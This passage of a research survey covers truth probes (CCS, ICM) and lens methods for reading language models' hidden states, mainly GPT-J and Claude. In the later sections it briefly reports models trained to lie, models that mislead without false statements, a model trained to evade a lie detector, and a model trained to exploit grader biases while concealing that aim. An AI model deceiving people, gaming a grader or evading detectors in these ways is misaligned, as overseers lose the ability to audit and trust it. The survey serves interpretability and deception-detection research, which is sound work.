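In the second experiment, the prompt introduced Alice, an expert on film reviews, and added, "Everyone agrees with her, and they always copy her answers." Each review was followed by Alice's opinion, chosen at random, and then by "What do you think? I think it is" and either "positive" or "negative". All the unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately but failed to predict the sentiment of the review. One mention of her opinion was enough to produce this result in Chinchilla and T5, while T5-FLAN-XXL required about five.

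This result may have little to do with what Alice believes. The DeepMind team point out that a probe would behave the same way if it detected only whether Alice's word matched the answer word. The wording of the prompt also matters, because if everybody copies Alice, the speaker would naturally say "I think it is positive" after Alice has said "positive", whatever the review was like. Under either explanation, the problem with CCS remains, because someone using it without labels would still have mistaken the result for the model's knowledge.

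### An unstated opinion and a change of prompt

In the third experiment, the prompt did not include Alice's answer for the new text. It contained examples of Alice sorting other texts by topic, correctly except when the topic was a company, and a note that she was an anti-capitalist who avoided the word "company". When the new text was about a company, almost half of the CCS probes on Chinchilla gave the answer that Alice would give. These probes were mostly right on other topics, so general inaccuracy does not explain the result.

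The other unsupervised methods still answered correctly about companies, as did all the methods on T5-FLAN-XXL. On plain T5, the probes mostly learned to recognise companies. The evidence that unsupervised probes pick up an *unstated* opinion therefore comes from one method on one model.

The fourth experiment varied the prompt without adding a distractor. The team asked Chinchilla to judge answers from TruthfulQA using three prompts: a plain one, one with an instruction to interpret questions literally and avoid common myths, and one attributing that instruction to a "Professor Smith". Accuracy was worst with the plain prompt, especially for the principal component and k-means. The team argue that such instructions should not affect a detector of knowledge. But the instruction may also lead the model to compute the literal truth more fully, in which case accuracy would improve because there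 is more knowledge to detect. In practice, nobody can tell which prompt is best without labels.

The team also compared the answers of CCS with those of the principal component. If two methods with accuracies of 90% and 80%, for example, made errors independently, they would agree on 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of questions. In every case, CCS and the principal component agreed more often than this kind of calculation predicts. Some extra agreement is unsurprising, because both methods use the same hidden states and are likely to fail on the same hard questions. Still, the result fits Emmons's view that the CCS loss contributes little.

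Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) polled themselves for *Discussion*, a summary of their DeepMind paper. They estimated a more than 95% chance that CCS would not directly help align AI systems, and a 70% chance that the wider family of consistency-based methods would not.

They expect the problem to persist because a model that predicts text benefits from representing what many kinds of people believe, including political groups, cultures and famous individuals. Each set of beliefs can be about as consistent as the truth. Burns had hoped there would be only a few such features to choose from.

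Critics replied that the distractors were unusually clean and prominent. In 2024, Laurito and colleagues proposed a partial repair, which sorts the pairs into clusters and then subtracts the averages within each cluster. In the example with "Banana" and "Shed", this would completely remove the leftover difference if the clusters matched the two words.

### Probes that fail on "not"

*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) tested probes on negated sentences in LLaMA-30B, which has 60 layers. Levinstein and Herrmann began with a supervised method from Azaria and Mitchell, who had trained small neural networks to classify statements such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya." The original datasets contained few negations, so Levinstein and Herrmann wrote negated statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun."

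The table shows percentage accuracy on scientific facts. For the first two columns of results, the probes were trained on other subjects, but not on scientific facts or any set of negations. For the last column, they were also trained on the original facts and 550 labelled negations about companies.

| Layer | Original facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, after wider training |
|---|---|---|---|
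| 60 | 82.6 | 40.8 | 52.6 |
| 56 | 82.1 | 37.3 | 56.8 |
| 52 | 81.0 | 37.3 | 60.1 |

A probe that ignored the word "not" would get about 18% of the negated facts right, because it would be wrong on the negation of every fact it had classified correctly. The actual scores lie between that figure and chance. The wider training helped, but the probes still did not get far above 50%, even though they had been trained on the positive version of every test sentence.

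CCS did no better. Levinstein and Herrmann used each sentence and its negation as a contrast pair, and the probes reached very low losses of 0.003 to 0.013 but accuracies of only 50% to 57%. In the last layer, the average output was 0.97 for sentences without "not" and 0.04 for sentences with it. The probe had learned to detect the negation, even though subtracting the average activations should have hidden it.

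The published figures come from a probe with a hidden layer of 100 units, which can separate two groups that have the same average but different shapes. A linear probe is much less able to do that, so the result is a less direct test of Burns and colleagues' method than it seems. However, Levinstein and Herrmann report similar results across a variety of set-ups.

### Properties that coincide with truth

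Better datasets could fix the failures on negation, but Levinstein and Herrmann doubt that they would isolate truth. Training a probe with labels requires statements whose truth is beyond dispute. For such statements, "true" coincides with "true and easy to verify online", "commonly believed" and "accepted by scientists", so the probe could have learned any of these. Nobody can confidently label the statements that would separate these properties, such as those about free will or the minimum wage.

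CCS avoids the labels, but its consistency condition is too weak. For any sentence $x$ and any property $P$, the laws of probability guarantee that

$$\Pr(x \wedge P(x)) + \Pr(\neg x \vee \neg P(x)) = 1.$$

So "true and commonly believed" and its opposite always add up to 1, as truth and falsehood do. But a probe scores a sentence $x$ and its negation, and both can lack this property. If $x$ is true but most people reject it, neither sentence is both true and commonly believed, so a probe for that property would give both a score of 0, which CCS penalises. "Commonly believed" on its own avoids this penalty as long as people accept exactly one of the two sentences, which makes it the more serious alternative to truth.

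Even an accurate probe might not report what the model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine an uncle whose stock tips are always wrong. A forecaster who reverses every tip will do well using only information from the uncle, but the forecasts will be the opposite of what the uncle believes. A CCS probe's probabilities may not match the model's confidence either. If the probe gives the two halves of a pair 0.6 and 0.4, its loss is 0.16, and moving to 0.99 and 0.01 reduces the loss to 0.0001. Training therefore pushes the probe towards certainty even if the model is unsure.

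None of this shows that language models lack beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann reject some critics' argument that a system trained only to predict the next word cannot have any, because it confuses the goal of training with the means of achieving it. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, and humans came to track the truth, at least in some areas, because doing so helped them reproduce. Tracking the truth might likewise help a model predict text, but experiments have to settle whether it does.

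### Four criteria for belief

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, the philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) later proposed four criteria for what such experiments should look for. A representation can meet each criterion to a greater or lesser degree, and the better it meets them, the more useful it is to call it a belief.

| Criterion | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | The representation is mostly right on questions where the model should know the answer |
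| Coherence | It respects logic, covers combinations such as "A and B", and does not change when the wording does |
| Uniformity | The same method of reading it works across subjects |
| Use | The model relies on it, in the way one relies on a belief, to decide what to output |

The criteria are meant to be applied together. Azaria and Mitchell relied on accuracy alone and Burns and colleagues mostly on coherence, and in both cases properties other than belief met the standard. Herrmann and Levinstein see some weak evidence against uniformity in work by Marks and Tegmark, who found that the direction separating true from false city statements differed between positive and negated sentences. Herrmann and Levinstein treat uniformity as partly a practical matter, since a better method of reading hidden states might find a common pattern where a single direction does not.

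Use is the hardest criterion to test. If a researcher changes a model's representation of "people" from plural to singular, the model should predict "is" instead of "are". The effects of changing a belief are harder to predict, because they depend on what else the model is doing. For example, a model that tries to deceive its user needs true beliefs as much as an honest one does. Interventions on the hidden state are easiest to interpret when the prompt only asks whether a statement is true. The CCS results on GPT-J are relevant to the first three criteria but not to use.

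### Quirky models

The strongest evidence that probes can read something like knowledge comes from the Quirky Models benchmark, on which EleutherAI later tested its own improved probes. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned six Pythia models, Llama-2 7B and Mistral 7B separately on each task, to answer correctly for Alice and wrongly for Bob. When the task is addition, for example, Bob accepts sums whose first digit is one too high.

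The table shows how well each probe found the truth on Bob's hard questions. A score of 0% means the probe did no better than one trained to predict Bob's answers, and 100% means it did as well as one trained with true labels on Alice's prompts. The second column of results is for unsupervised probes that could train on all the data, including the hard questions and Bob's prompts.

| Probe | Trained on Alice's easy questions | Trained on everything |
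|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 75% | – |
| Difference of means on contrast pairs | 72% | – |
| Logistic regression on single prompts | 68% | – |
| CCS | 54% | 15% |
| Principal component of contrast pairs | 54% | 36% |

The best probe had an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.53 for the floor and 0.87 for the ceiling. These models therefore retained much of the information about the right answer while giving the wrong one, and probes trained without Bob's prompts could extract it. Probes on the middle layers worked best. Those on later layers sometimes followed the model's output instead of the right answer, a result similar to that of the false-label experiments on GPT-J.

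The results for CCS are mixed. Its probes rarely switched to Bob's answers, and their accuracy on Alice's easy questions was a good predictor of their accuracy with Bob. But unsupervised methods are meant to be useful because they can train on questions nobody can label, and CCS did much worse when trained on such questions. It was also sensitive to wording. On Mistral 7B, it scored 67% with a single prompt format and −1% with a mixture of formats, while logistic regression on contrast pairs fell only from 87% to 83%.

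The DeepMind objection applies here too. A probe trained on Alice's answers might have found "what Alice would say" rather than what is true. The fine-tuned model needs to represent Alice's answers, and in these experiments they are always true. Separating the two would require questions that Alice gets wrong and the model can answer. The models had also learned their mistakes through a light form of fine-tuning that changes few weights, which might have left their original knowledge unusually intact. With full fine-tuning, the best probe's score fell from 76% to 69% on the models tested both ways, so the light fine-tuning explains at most a small part of the result.

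### From simple statements to lies

Burns and colleagues had already found that CCS probes transferred between tasks such as sentiment and question answering. In 2025, Bao and colleagues reported that supervised probes trained on simple declarative statements transferred to harder multiple-choice questions. This is evidence for uniformity across formats as well as subjects. It does not rule out that the probes track what is commonly believed, since such probes would transfer just as well.

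Lies are a harder test, because the output and the supposed belief differ. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) compared two kinds of activation probe with two other detectors on 31 open models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters. When a prompt told the models to lie, all four detectors worked better on more capable models. Cooney then trained 13 models to lie and checked their written reasoning for signs that they believed the opposite of what they said. The probes' performance dropped sharply on these models. A detector that read the reasoning still had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because Cooney had selected models whose beliefs were readable there.

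According to an online summary of *Did you lie?*, most earlier models trained to lie do not verifiably hold a belief that contradicts what they say, which matters for any claim that a probe has found such a belief. The poor results also contrast with those on the quirky models, but Mallen and colleagues tested each probe on the same model and task they trained it on, and a general lie detector has to work more broadly.

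A probe that tracked truth perfectly would still miss some deception. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some open models reliably mislead without stating anything false. Models can also learn to evade a detector. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) describes a model that was successfully trained to do so, and recommends using the readout as one signal among several.

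### Labels that predict each other

Newer unsupervised methods still rely on consistency but don't use a probe. *Unsupervised Elicitation* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, including Burns) describes the leading one, internal coherence maximization (ICM). ICM searches for a set of true-or-false labels that are mutually predictable and logically consistent. Labels are mutually predictable when the model assigns a high probability to each one after being shown all the others as examples. Logical consistency means, for example, that two incompatible answers to the same sum can't both be labelled true.

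Trying every combination of labels is impossible, since even 1,000 questions have $2^{1000}$ combinations. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* explains that ICM instead starts with a few random labels. It then repeatedly picks a new example, labels it, repairs any contradictions this causes, and keeps or rejects the change. It is much more likely to pick examples logically connected to those it has already labelled.

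This method outperformed CCS on GSM8K and TruthfulQA, and Wen and colleagues found it competitive with training on human labels on both tests. They also used it to train a chat assistant from the base model of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5, and the assistant outperformed one trained with human supervision.

ICM checks far more relations between answers than CCS, which looks only at a statement and its opposite. But a set of popular opinions can also be mutually predictable, and a follow-up, *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026), shows that ICM will find one. The paper used ICM to infer how people from particular countries would answer survey questions. Prompting with the inferred labels as examples gave 71.7% accuracy on GlobalOpinionQA, against 71.2% with real survey labels. Labels that were equally accurate but less coherent did worse. So coherence helps to recover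 a point of view, whether or not that view is true.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theoretical account that helps explain this. It treats coherence as a preference for sets of answers to which the pretrained model already assigns high probability. On this account, ICM draws on what the model learned from human text, which contains both facts and widely shared errors.

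### Tests with a more prominent rival

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the DeepMind objection also applies to the newer methods. It uses two Llama 3.1 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and covers four methods: CCS, the principal component, probes trained on easy labelled questions, and a method related to ICM that needs less compute. In the last of these, the model labels a set of questions, then repeatedly relabels them using its own labels as examples. Earlier work had found that these labels were often about as accurate as ICM's.

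Some of Canavan and colleagues' datasets had a second feature that competed with truth. In one, each political statement had both a truth value and a political leaning, and the prompt specified which to judge. Most methods found the leaning even when the prompt specified truth. On comments from a news site, they found toxicity when the prompt specified a different feature. These features occur naturally in the data, unlike "Banana" and "Shed", so the complaint that the DeepMind distractors were artificial doesn't apply to these results. The unsupervised probes failed even though the researchers used labels to choose the better of each probe's two directions.

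Other tests used a task about spotting malicious computer commands and varied the share of safe examples in the training data from 50% to 100%. The unsupervised methods already did badly at 50%, partly because they picked up features such as the length of the answer, and they often got worse as that share rose.

Canavan and colleagues also tried combining several unsupervised predictors, hoping that at least one would track the truth. This is close to Burns's idea of listing all the truth-like features. One such combination avoided tracking political leaning on the political statements, but not toxicity on the news comments. They also tried mixing unsupervised training with easy labelled questions. No method was reliable on all the tests, according to the team's summary, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026).

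The last test mixed mathematics problems with political value judgements, which have no agreed right answer. A method that read the model's knowledge should have given high confidence on the mathematics and low confidence on the politics. Many gave at least as much confidence on the politics, and the relative of ICM marked every politically liberal answer as correct.

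## 2023–2026: what a lens reading says about the model's own computation

Lens readings raise a version of the question about truth probes. If the logit lens decodes the state after layer 20 of GPT-J to "Paris", GPT-J would output "Paris" without its last eight layers. This doesn't establish that the full model predicts "Paris" at layer 20, because the last eight layers may use the same state for something else. A tuned-lens reading doesn't necessarily match even the shortened model's output, because the translator adds a step that none of the model's layers performs.

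Lens readings face two nearly opposite objections. The tuned lens can show an answer before the model has computed it, and a lens built around the next token can miss information that the model uses only later. Anthropic's Jacobian lens, published in July 2026, is meant to address both. Most of this work used models other than GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B. The main exception is *Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023), which recovered later tokens from single hidden states of GPT-J.

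### An answer that appears too early

Suppose a prompt asks for the colour of the fourth planet from the sun, and a toy model answers it using two layers and a hidden state of two numbers. Layer 1 identifies the planet and sets the first number to 1 for Mars or −1 for Neptune. Layer 2 looks up the colour. It adds 3 to the second number for red if the first number is above 0.5, subtracts 3 for blue if the first number is below −0.5, and otherwise does nothing. The unembedding columns are (2, 0) for "Mars", (−2, 0) for "Neptune", (0, 2) for "red" and (0, −2) for "blue". The example again leaves out normalisation.

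| Reading for the Mars prompt | Vector decoded | "Mars" | "red" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens after layer 1 | (1, 0) | 78% | 10% |
| Tuned lens after layer 1 | (1, 3) | 2% | 98% |
| Model's output after layer 2 | (1, 3) | 2% | 98% |

During training of the layer 1 translator, the model's final output is always "red" when the first number is 1 and "blue" when it is −1. A matrix that adds three times the first number to the second reproduces both outputs exactly. The tuned lens therefore reads "red" when the model has identified Mars but has not yet looked up a colour. If layer 2 did not run, the model would answer "Mars", but the tuned lens would still read "red".

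In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic found this pattern in Claude models. On a similar question about Mars, the tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the way through the network onwards, while their own lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red". In roughly the first third of the network, the tuned lens's matrices had almost no effect, and its advantage over the logit lens came from the bias vectors. Because a bias vector is the same for every input, those early readings hardly depended on the prompt. The low early perplexity of the tuned lens on GPT-NeoX-20B could have the same cause, but nobody appears to have checked.

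Belrose and colleagues have a partial defence, because they trained the translators on the model's own output instead of the real text. This prevents the translators from adding knowledge from outside the model, but they could still add knowledge that the model applies only in a later layer, such as the colour of Mars in the toy model.

The tuned lens's causal tests, which erase directions from the hidden state, can show that the lens relies on features the model uses, but they don't show that the model has already turned those features into a prediction either. In the toy model, replacing the first number with its average of 0 removes "red" from the lens's reading. It also keeps layer 2 below its threshold, which removes "red" from the model's output. The lens and the model agree perfectly on this test, even though the lens reads "red" one layer before the model computes it. The tests also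 covered only small Pythia models, not GPT-NeoX-20B.

A tuned-lens trajectory on GPT-NeoX-20B is therefore best read as a measure of how well the final answer can be predicted from each layer. The objection doesn't apply to the false-label experiments on GPT-J, because Halawi and colleagues used the logit lens, which has no trained part.

### Information about later tokens

A next-token lens can miss information that a model has already looked up, as Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind illustrates in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a set of reviews that Anthropic invited. In "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", a model looks up what it has learned about Jordan, including basketball and Chicago, at the token "Jordan", before the word "sport" appears. "Basketball" rarely comes straight after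 "Jordan", so a lens that scores the next token is unlikely to rank it highly there.

The hidden state at position $t$ normally serves to predict the token at $t+1$. Pal and colleagues used linear approximations and causal interventions to measure how well a single hidden state in GPT-J also predicts the tokens at $t+2$ and beyond. At some layers, predictions from a single state matched GPT-J's own predictions of subsequent tokens more than 48% of the time.

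Random guessing is a weak baseline, since it would almost never succeed with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. The fair comparison is with a predictor given only the next token. If the state after "New" predicts "York", then "City" is a good guess for the following token, whether or not GPT-J represents "City" at that stage. The linear approximations are also open to the same objection as the tuned lens, since a fitted map can learn what usually follows. Still, the result shows GPT-J's hidden states allow predictions well beyond what the logit lens displays, so a word's absence from a lens reading is poor evidence that the model doesn't represent it.

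### Right and wrong answers that rise together

If a model's preference for the truth grows from layer to layer, its output might improve if one subtracted what the earlier layers favour. Chuang and colleagues built a method called DoLa on this idea. It decodes the earlier layers with the logit lens and picks the one whose distribution $q_P$ differs most from the final distribution $q_L$. It then scores each reasonably probable token $v$ by

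$$\log\frac{q_L(v)}{q_P(v)}.$$

Suppose the final layer gives the right answer a probability of 40% and a wrong one 50%, while the earlier layer gave them 10% and 40%. DoLa picks the right answer because its probability grew by a factor of 4, while the wrong answer's grew by a factor of 1.25.

Chuang and colleagues tested DoLa only on the first Llama family. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested it on ten models. Accuracy on the version of TruthfulQA with one correct option per question rose from 26% to 32% on the original 7-billion-parameter Llama and from 23% to 26% on Pythia 6.9B. It stayed the same on five models and fell on three, by five points on the largest Qwen 2. These results came from searching for the settings that scored best on this same measure, so the comparison favoured DoLa.

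The layer-by-layer readings suggest a reason. The right and wrong answers both had low probabilities in the early layers, then rose sharply at the same layer. If the earlier layer gives both answers 0.1%, the ratios in the example become 400 and 500, and the wrong answer still scores higher. Da Silva and colleagues conclude that factual knowledge does not emerge gradually enough for the contrast to help. In GPT-J, middle layers did favour right answers more than the full model did when the prompt contained false labels, but these results suggest that we should not expect the same pattern in other models or with ordinary prompts.

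GPT-J appears in another part of their study, on task vectors. A researcher runs the model on a few worked examples, saves the hidden state from one layer as the task vector, and substitutes it for the state at that layer on a prompt without examples. If the saved state contains the task, the model should perform it. A related method, function vectors, adds the average outputs of selected attention heads instead. Earlier work had found that about ten heads were generally enough in GPT-J. Across 36 models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, the effects of both methods varied widely, and many models showed no improvement or got worse.

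The opening chart of *Steering off Course* contrasts GPT-J, which illustrates earlier findings on task vectors, with Pythia 6.9B, which illustrates unreliable behaviour. The Pythia models are GPT-NeoX-20B's closest relatives, so success on GPT-J is weak evidence about GPT-NeoX-20B. But a failed intervention doesn't show that a lens reading was wrong, because the saved state may contain the task in a form that works only in its original context.

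### How the Jacobian lens works

Gurnee and colleagues' lens starts from a different question: if the hidden state changed slightly, how would the final state change? The answer is a matrix called the Jacobian. Each entry gives the rate at which one number in the final state changes with one number in the intermediate state. They compute it for the current position $t$ and for every later position $t'$ in the text, since attention carries information forward, and average over positions and 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each:

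$$J_l = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{l,t}}\right].$$

The lens then multiplies the hidden state by this matrix and decodes the result as usual:

$$\mathrm{JacobianLens}_l(h_l) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(J_l h_l).$$

If $J_l$ is the identity matrix, this is the logit lens. $J_l$ has the same size as the matrix in a tuned-lens translator, but it is computed from the model's derivatives rather than fitted to the model's outputs, and there is no bias vector.

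In the toy model, raising the first number from 1 to 1.01 raises the first number of the final state by 0.01. The second number stays the same, because layer 2 was already above its threshold and still adds 3. The Jacobian is therefore the identity, and the lens reads "Mars" after layer 1. Nanda explains the advantage over regression in much the same way. A regression finds whatever the final state usually contains when the model is processing basketball, including associations that later layers have yet to compute, whereas a tiny change doesn't trigger that later processing.

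This explanation depends on later layers working like switches. If layer 2 had no threshold and added three times the first number to the second, the small change would reach the second number, the Jacobian would equal the translator's matrix, and the Jacobian lens would read "red" as early as the tuned lens does.

The averaging is another source of error. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) points out that a Jacobian describes small changes near one particular state, whereas the lens averages over prompts, tokens and future positions. If a direction raises the score of "basketball" by 1 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 1 in the other half, the average is zero, so the lens shows no effect. Gurnee and colleagues consider the averaging essential because it separates a general tendency to say a word from the word's role in one prompt. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through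 Lenses* (2026) tries a compromise by sorting each layer's states into eight clusters and computing a separate average for each.

### What Anthropic claims for it

Gurnee and colleagues argue that the lens picks out concepts the model is ready to put into words, whether or not it is about to say them. In one experiment, they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, the lens showed "Soccer". When they replaced the hidden state's component along the "Soccer" direction with an equal component along the "Rugby" direction, the model answered "Rugby".

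They also split the model's representations of concepts into a part made of a few lens directions and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only 6–7% of the variance. Swapping one concept's lens part for another's brought the new concept into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when the remainder was swapped. This is better evidence than a reading alone, because it shows that the model's reports depend on the directions the lens finds. Gurnee and colleagues also compare these directions to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists think underlies conscious access. Nanda accepts that models have some kind of working memory and that the lens gives access to it, but takes no strong position on the comparison with the brain.

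The comparison of the three lenses used six sets of prompts in which the model had to compute a known intermediate concept, such as Mars, that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. The Jacobian lens ranked the intermediate concepts highest on all six sets, though its lead over the logit lens was modest on two. The tuned lens came last. It found almost none of the intermediate concepts on two sets, but the next token in those sets was a full stop or a line break, and a lens that predicts the next token should show that token.

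The order was nearly reversed for predicting the model's next token. The tuned lens was best at every layer and the Jacobian lens was worst, with a higher KL divergence than the logit lens through most of the network. *Silent Alarm* (2026) warns against treating the Jacobian lens's output as a next-token prediction. If the lens decodes a layer to "Mars", that supports the conclusion that such a state, on average, makes the model more likely to say "Mars" at some point.

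The lens can identify only concepts that correspond to a single token, so "blackmail" shows up as "black". It also lists concepts without their relations, so a reading with "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show which role each plays in the computation.

### Replications on Qwen and GPT-2

Nanda's group fitted a Jacobian lens to Qwen 3.6 27B with only 25 prompts. The tests on multilingual text and misspelled words worked, but those on poetry and arithmetic failed, which Nanda attributes to possible set-up errors or a weaker model. On questions that require two facts, swapping the intermediate concept changed the answer, but swapping the answer itself always worked better. The first swap may work only because related concepts, such as France and Paris, have related directions, so changing one partly changes the other. In Anthropic's tests on Claude, swapping the intermediate concept was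 more effective in the relevant layers, which is evidence against that explanation for Claude.

On GPT-2, the main test was how highly each lens ranked the model's own next token. The Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens throughout the smallest model and at 22 of 23 layers of the next size up. It also came last on this test in Anthropic's measurements. At layer 9 of the smallest model, it was also worse at predicting each of the five tokens after the next one. That result is harder to dismiss because the lens's design takes future positions into account.

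Fitting the Jacobian lens on 150 prompts instead of the original 30 made little difference. Excluding more of each prompt's opening tokens from the average improved the lens's typical rank in the early layers from about 8,300 to about 400, but it still did worse than the logit lens. The replication covers two small models from a family on which the logit lens works unusually well, and it did not test whether either lens finds intermediate concepts. GPT-J is about 17 times the size of the larger model, so the result is weak evidence of how the Jacobian lens would perform on GPT-J.

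### Different uses of depth

Comparing the lenses' readings gives a rough picture of how a model uses its layers. In the first third of Claude's network, no two lenses gave matching readings, and none of the readings seemed meaningful. Between about 38% and 58% of the way through, the Jacobian lens showed intermediate concepts that the logit lens mostly did not. From about 62%, the logit lens began to show them too, and in the last few layers all three lenses showed the next token.

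Halawi and colleagues decoded GPT-J at layer 16 of 28, 57% of the way through the model. If GPT-J's layers divided up as Claude's do, the logit lens would still miss a good deal at that depth. But the two models are very different, and Da Silva and colleagues cite work in which the layers that begin to promote an answer differ from model to model.

Looped transformers send the hidden state through the same layers repeatedly. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) first treated each of two such models as one long network and aimed the lens at the final state, as on an ordinary transformer. The readings failed on both models. Lenses worked when aimed at targets that the earlier state could influence, and changing the state along the lenses' directions altered the models' answers as expected. A lens reading therefore depends on the chosen endpoint as well as on the hidden state.

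### Looking for what a model does not say

Auditors use lenses to look for information that a model represents but leaves out of its answer. Gurnee and colleagues tested this use on a model that other researchers had trained to exploit the biases of an automated grader and to conceal that aim. At the start of the model's responses, the Jacobian lens often ranked "reward" or "bias" among the top 25 tokens, even when the prompt was "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word appeared in the Jacobian lens readings for a comparison model without the hidden aim, or in the logit lens readings for the model that had it.

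However, models with a planted secret may be unusually easy to read. Nanda notes that narrow training can leave a model representing its training topic nearly all the time. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) applied both lenses to such models and concluded that their interpretability depends strongly on the training method.

The logit lens does better in other studies. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) looked for answers that the Italian model Minerva-7B represented but did not give. Between 61% and 94% of the model's depth, the Jacobian lens found such answers for 25 prompts and the logit lens for 21. *Silent Dissent* (2026) used both lenses on models that switch from their own view to the majority's, and reports that these models still represent the premise they started from.

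Which words an auditor looks for can matter as much as which lens they use. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used Jacobian-lens readings from just before the response to predict whether a model would produce a marker it had learned in training. Anthropic's word list gave a median AUROC of 0.531 over four benchmarks, barely above chance. A longer list gave 0.717 from the same hidden states, though it scored 0.821 on one benchmark and only 0.516 on another. A negative result could therefore mean that the auditor looked for the wrong words.

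The same problem affects attempts to test belief. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) counted words related to falsity in Jacobian-lens readings. In an ordinary model, these words were much more common when the prompt stated a false fact than when it stated no fact. In a model trained to accept facts placed in a special tag, the counts were similar for false and true facts. The trained model may no longer represent the false fact as false, or it may represent the falsity in a form without a matching word, which a linear probe might still detect.

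### Whether the newer tools reached GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B

There appear to be no published Jacobian-lens results for GPT-J or GPT-NeoX-20B. Anthropic applied the lens to Claude, and the models Neuronpedia added soon after it launched the lens came from the Gemma, Llama, GPT-OSS and Qwen families. Pal and colleagues' experiments on GPT-J predate the Jacobian lens by almost three years. The 2025 tests of task and function vectors on GPT-J changed the model's behaviour without decoding its states into words.

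Fitting the lens is computationally practical. It takes one backward pass per prompt for each dimension of the hidden state, and Gurnee and colleagues found that ten prompts were enough to beat the other lenses on Claude. Ten prompts would require 40,960 short passes for GPT-J and 61,440 for GPT-NeoX-20B. Nanda's group used four prompts to fit a lens to a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters in about an hour on eight H200 GPUs.

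An obvious first use of a Jacobian lens would be on the false-label prompts from SICK, where the logit lens did not reveal a correct answer in GPT-J's middle layers. The Jacobian lens could show whether those layers represent the relation between the two sentences in a form that the logit lens cannot decode.
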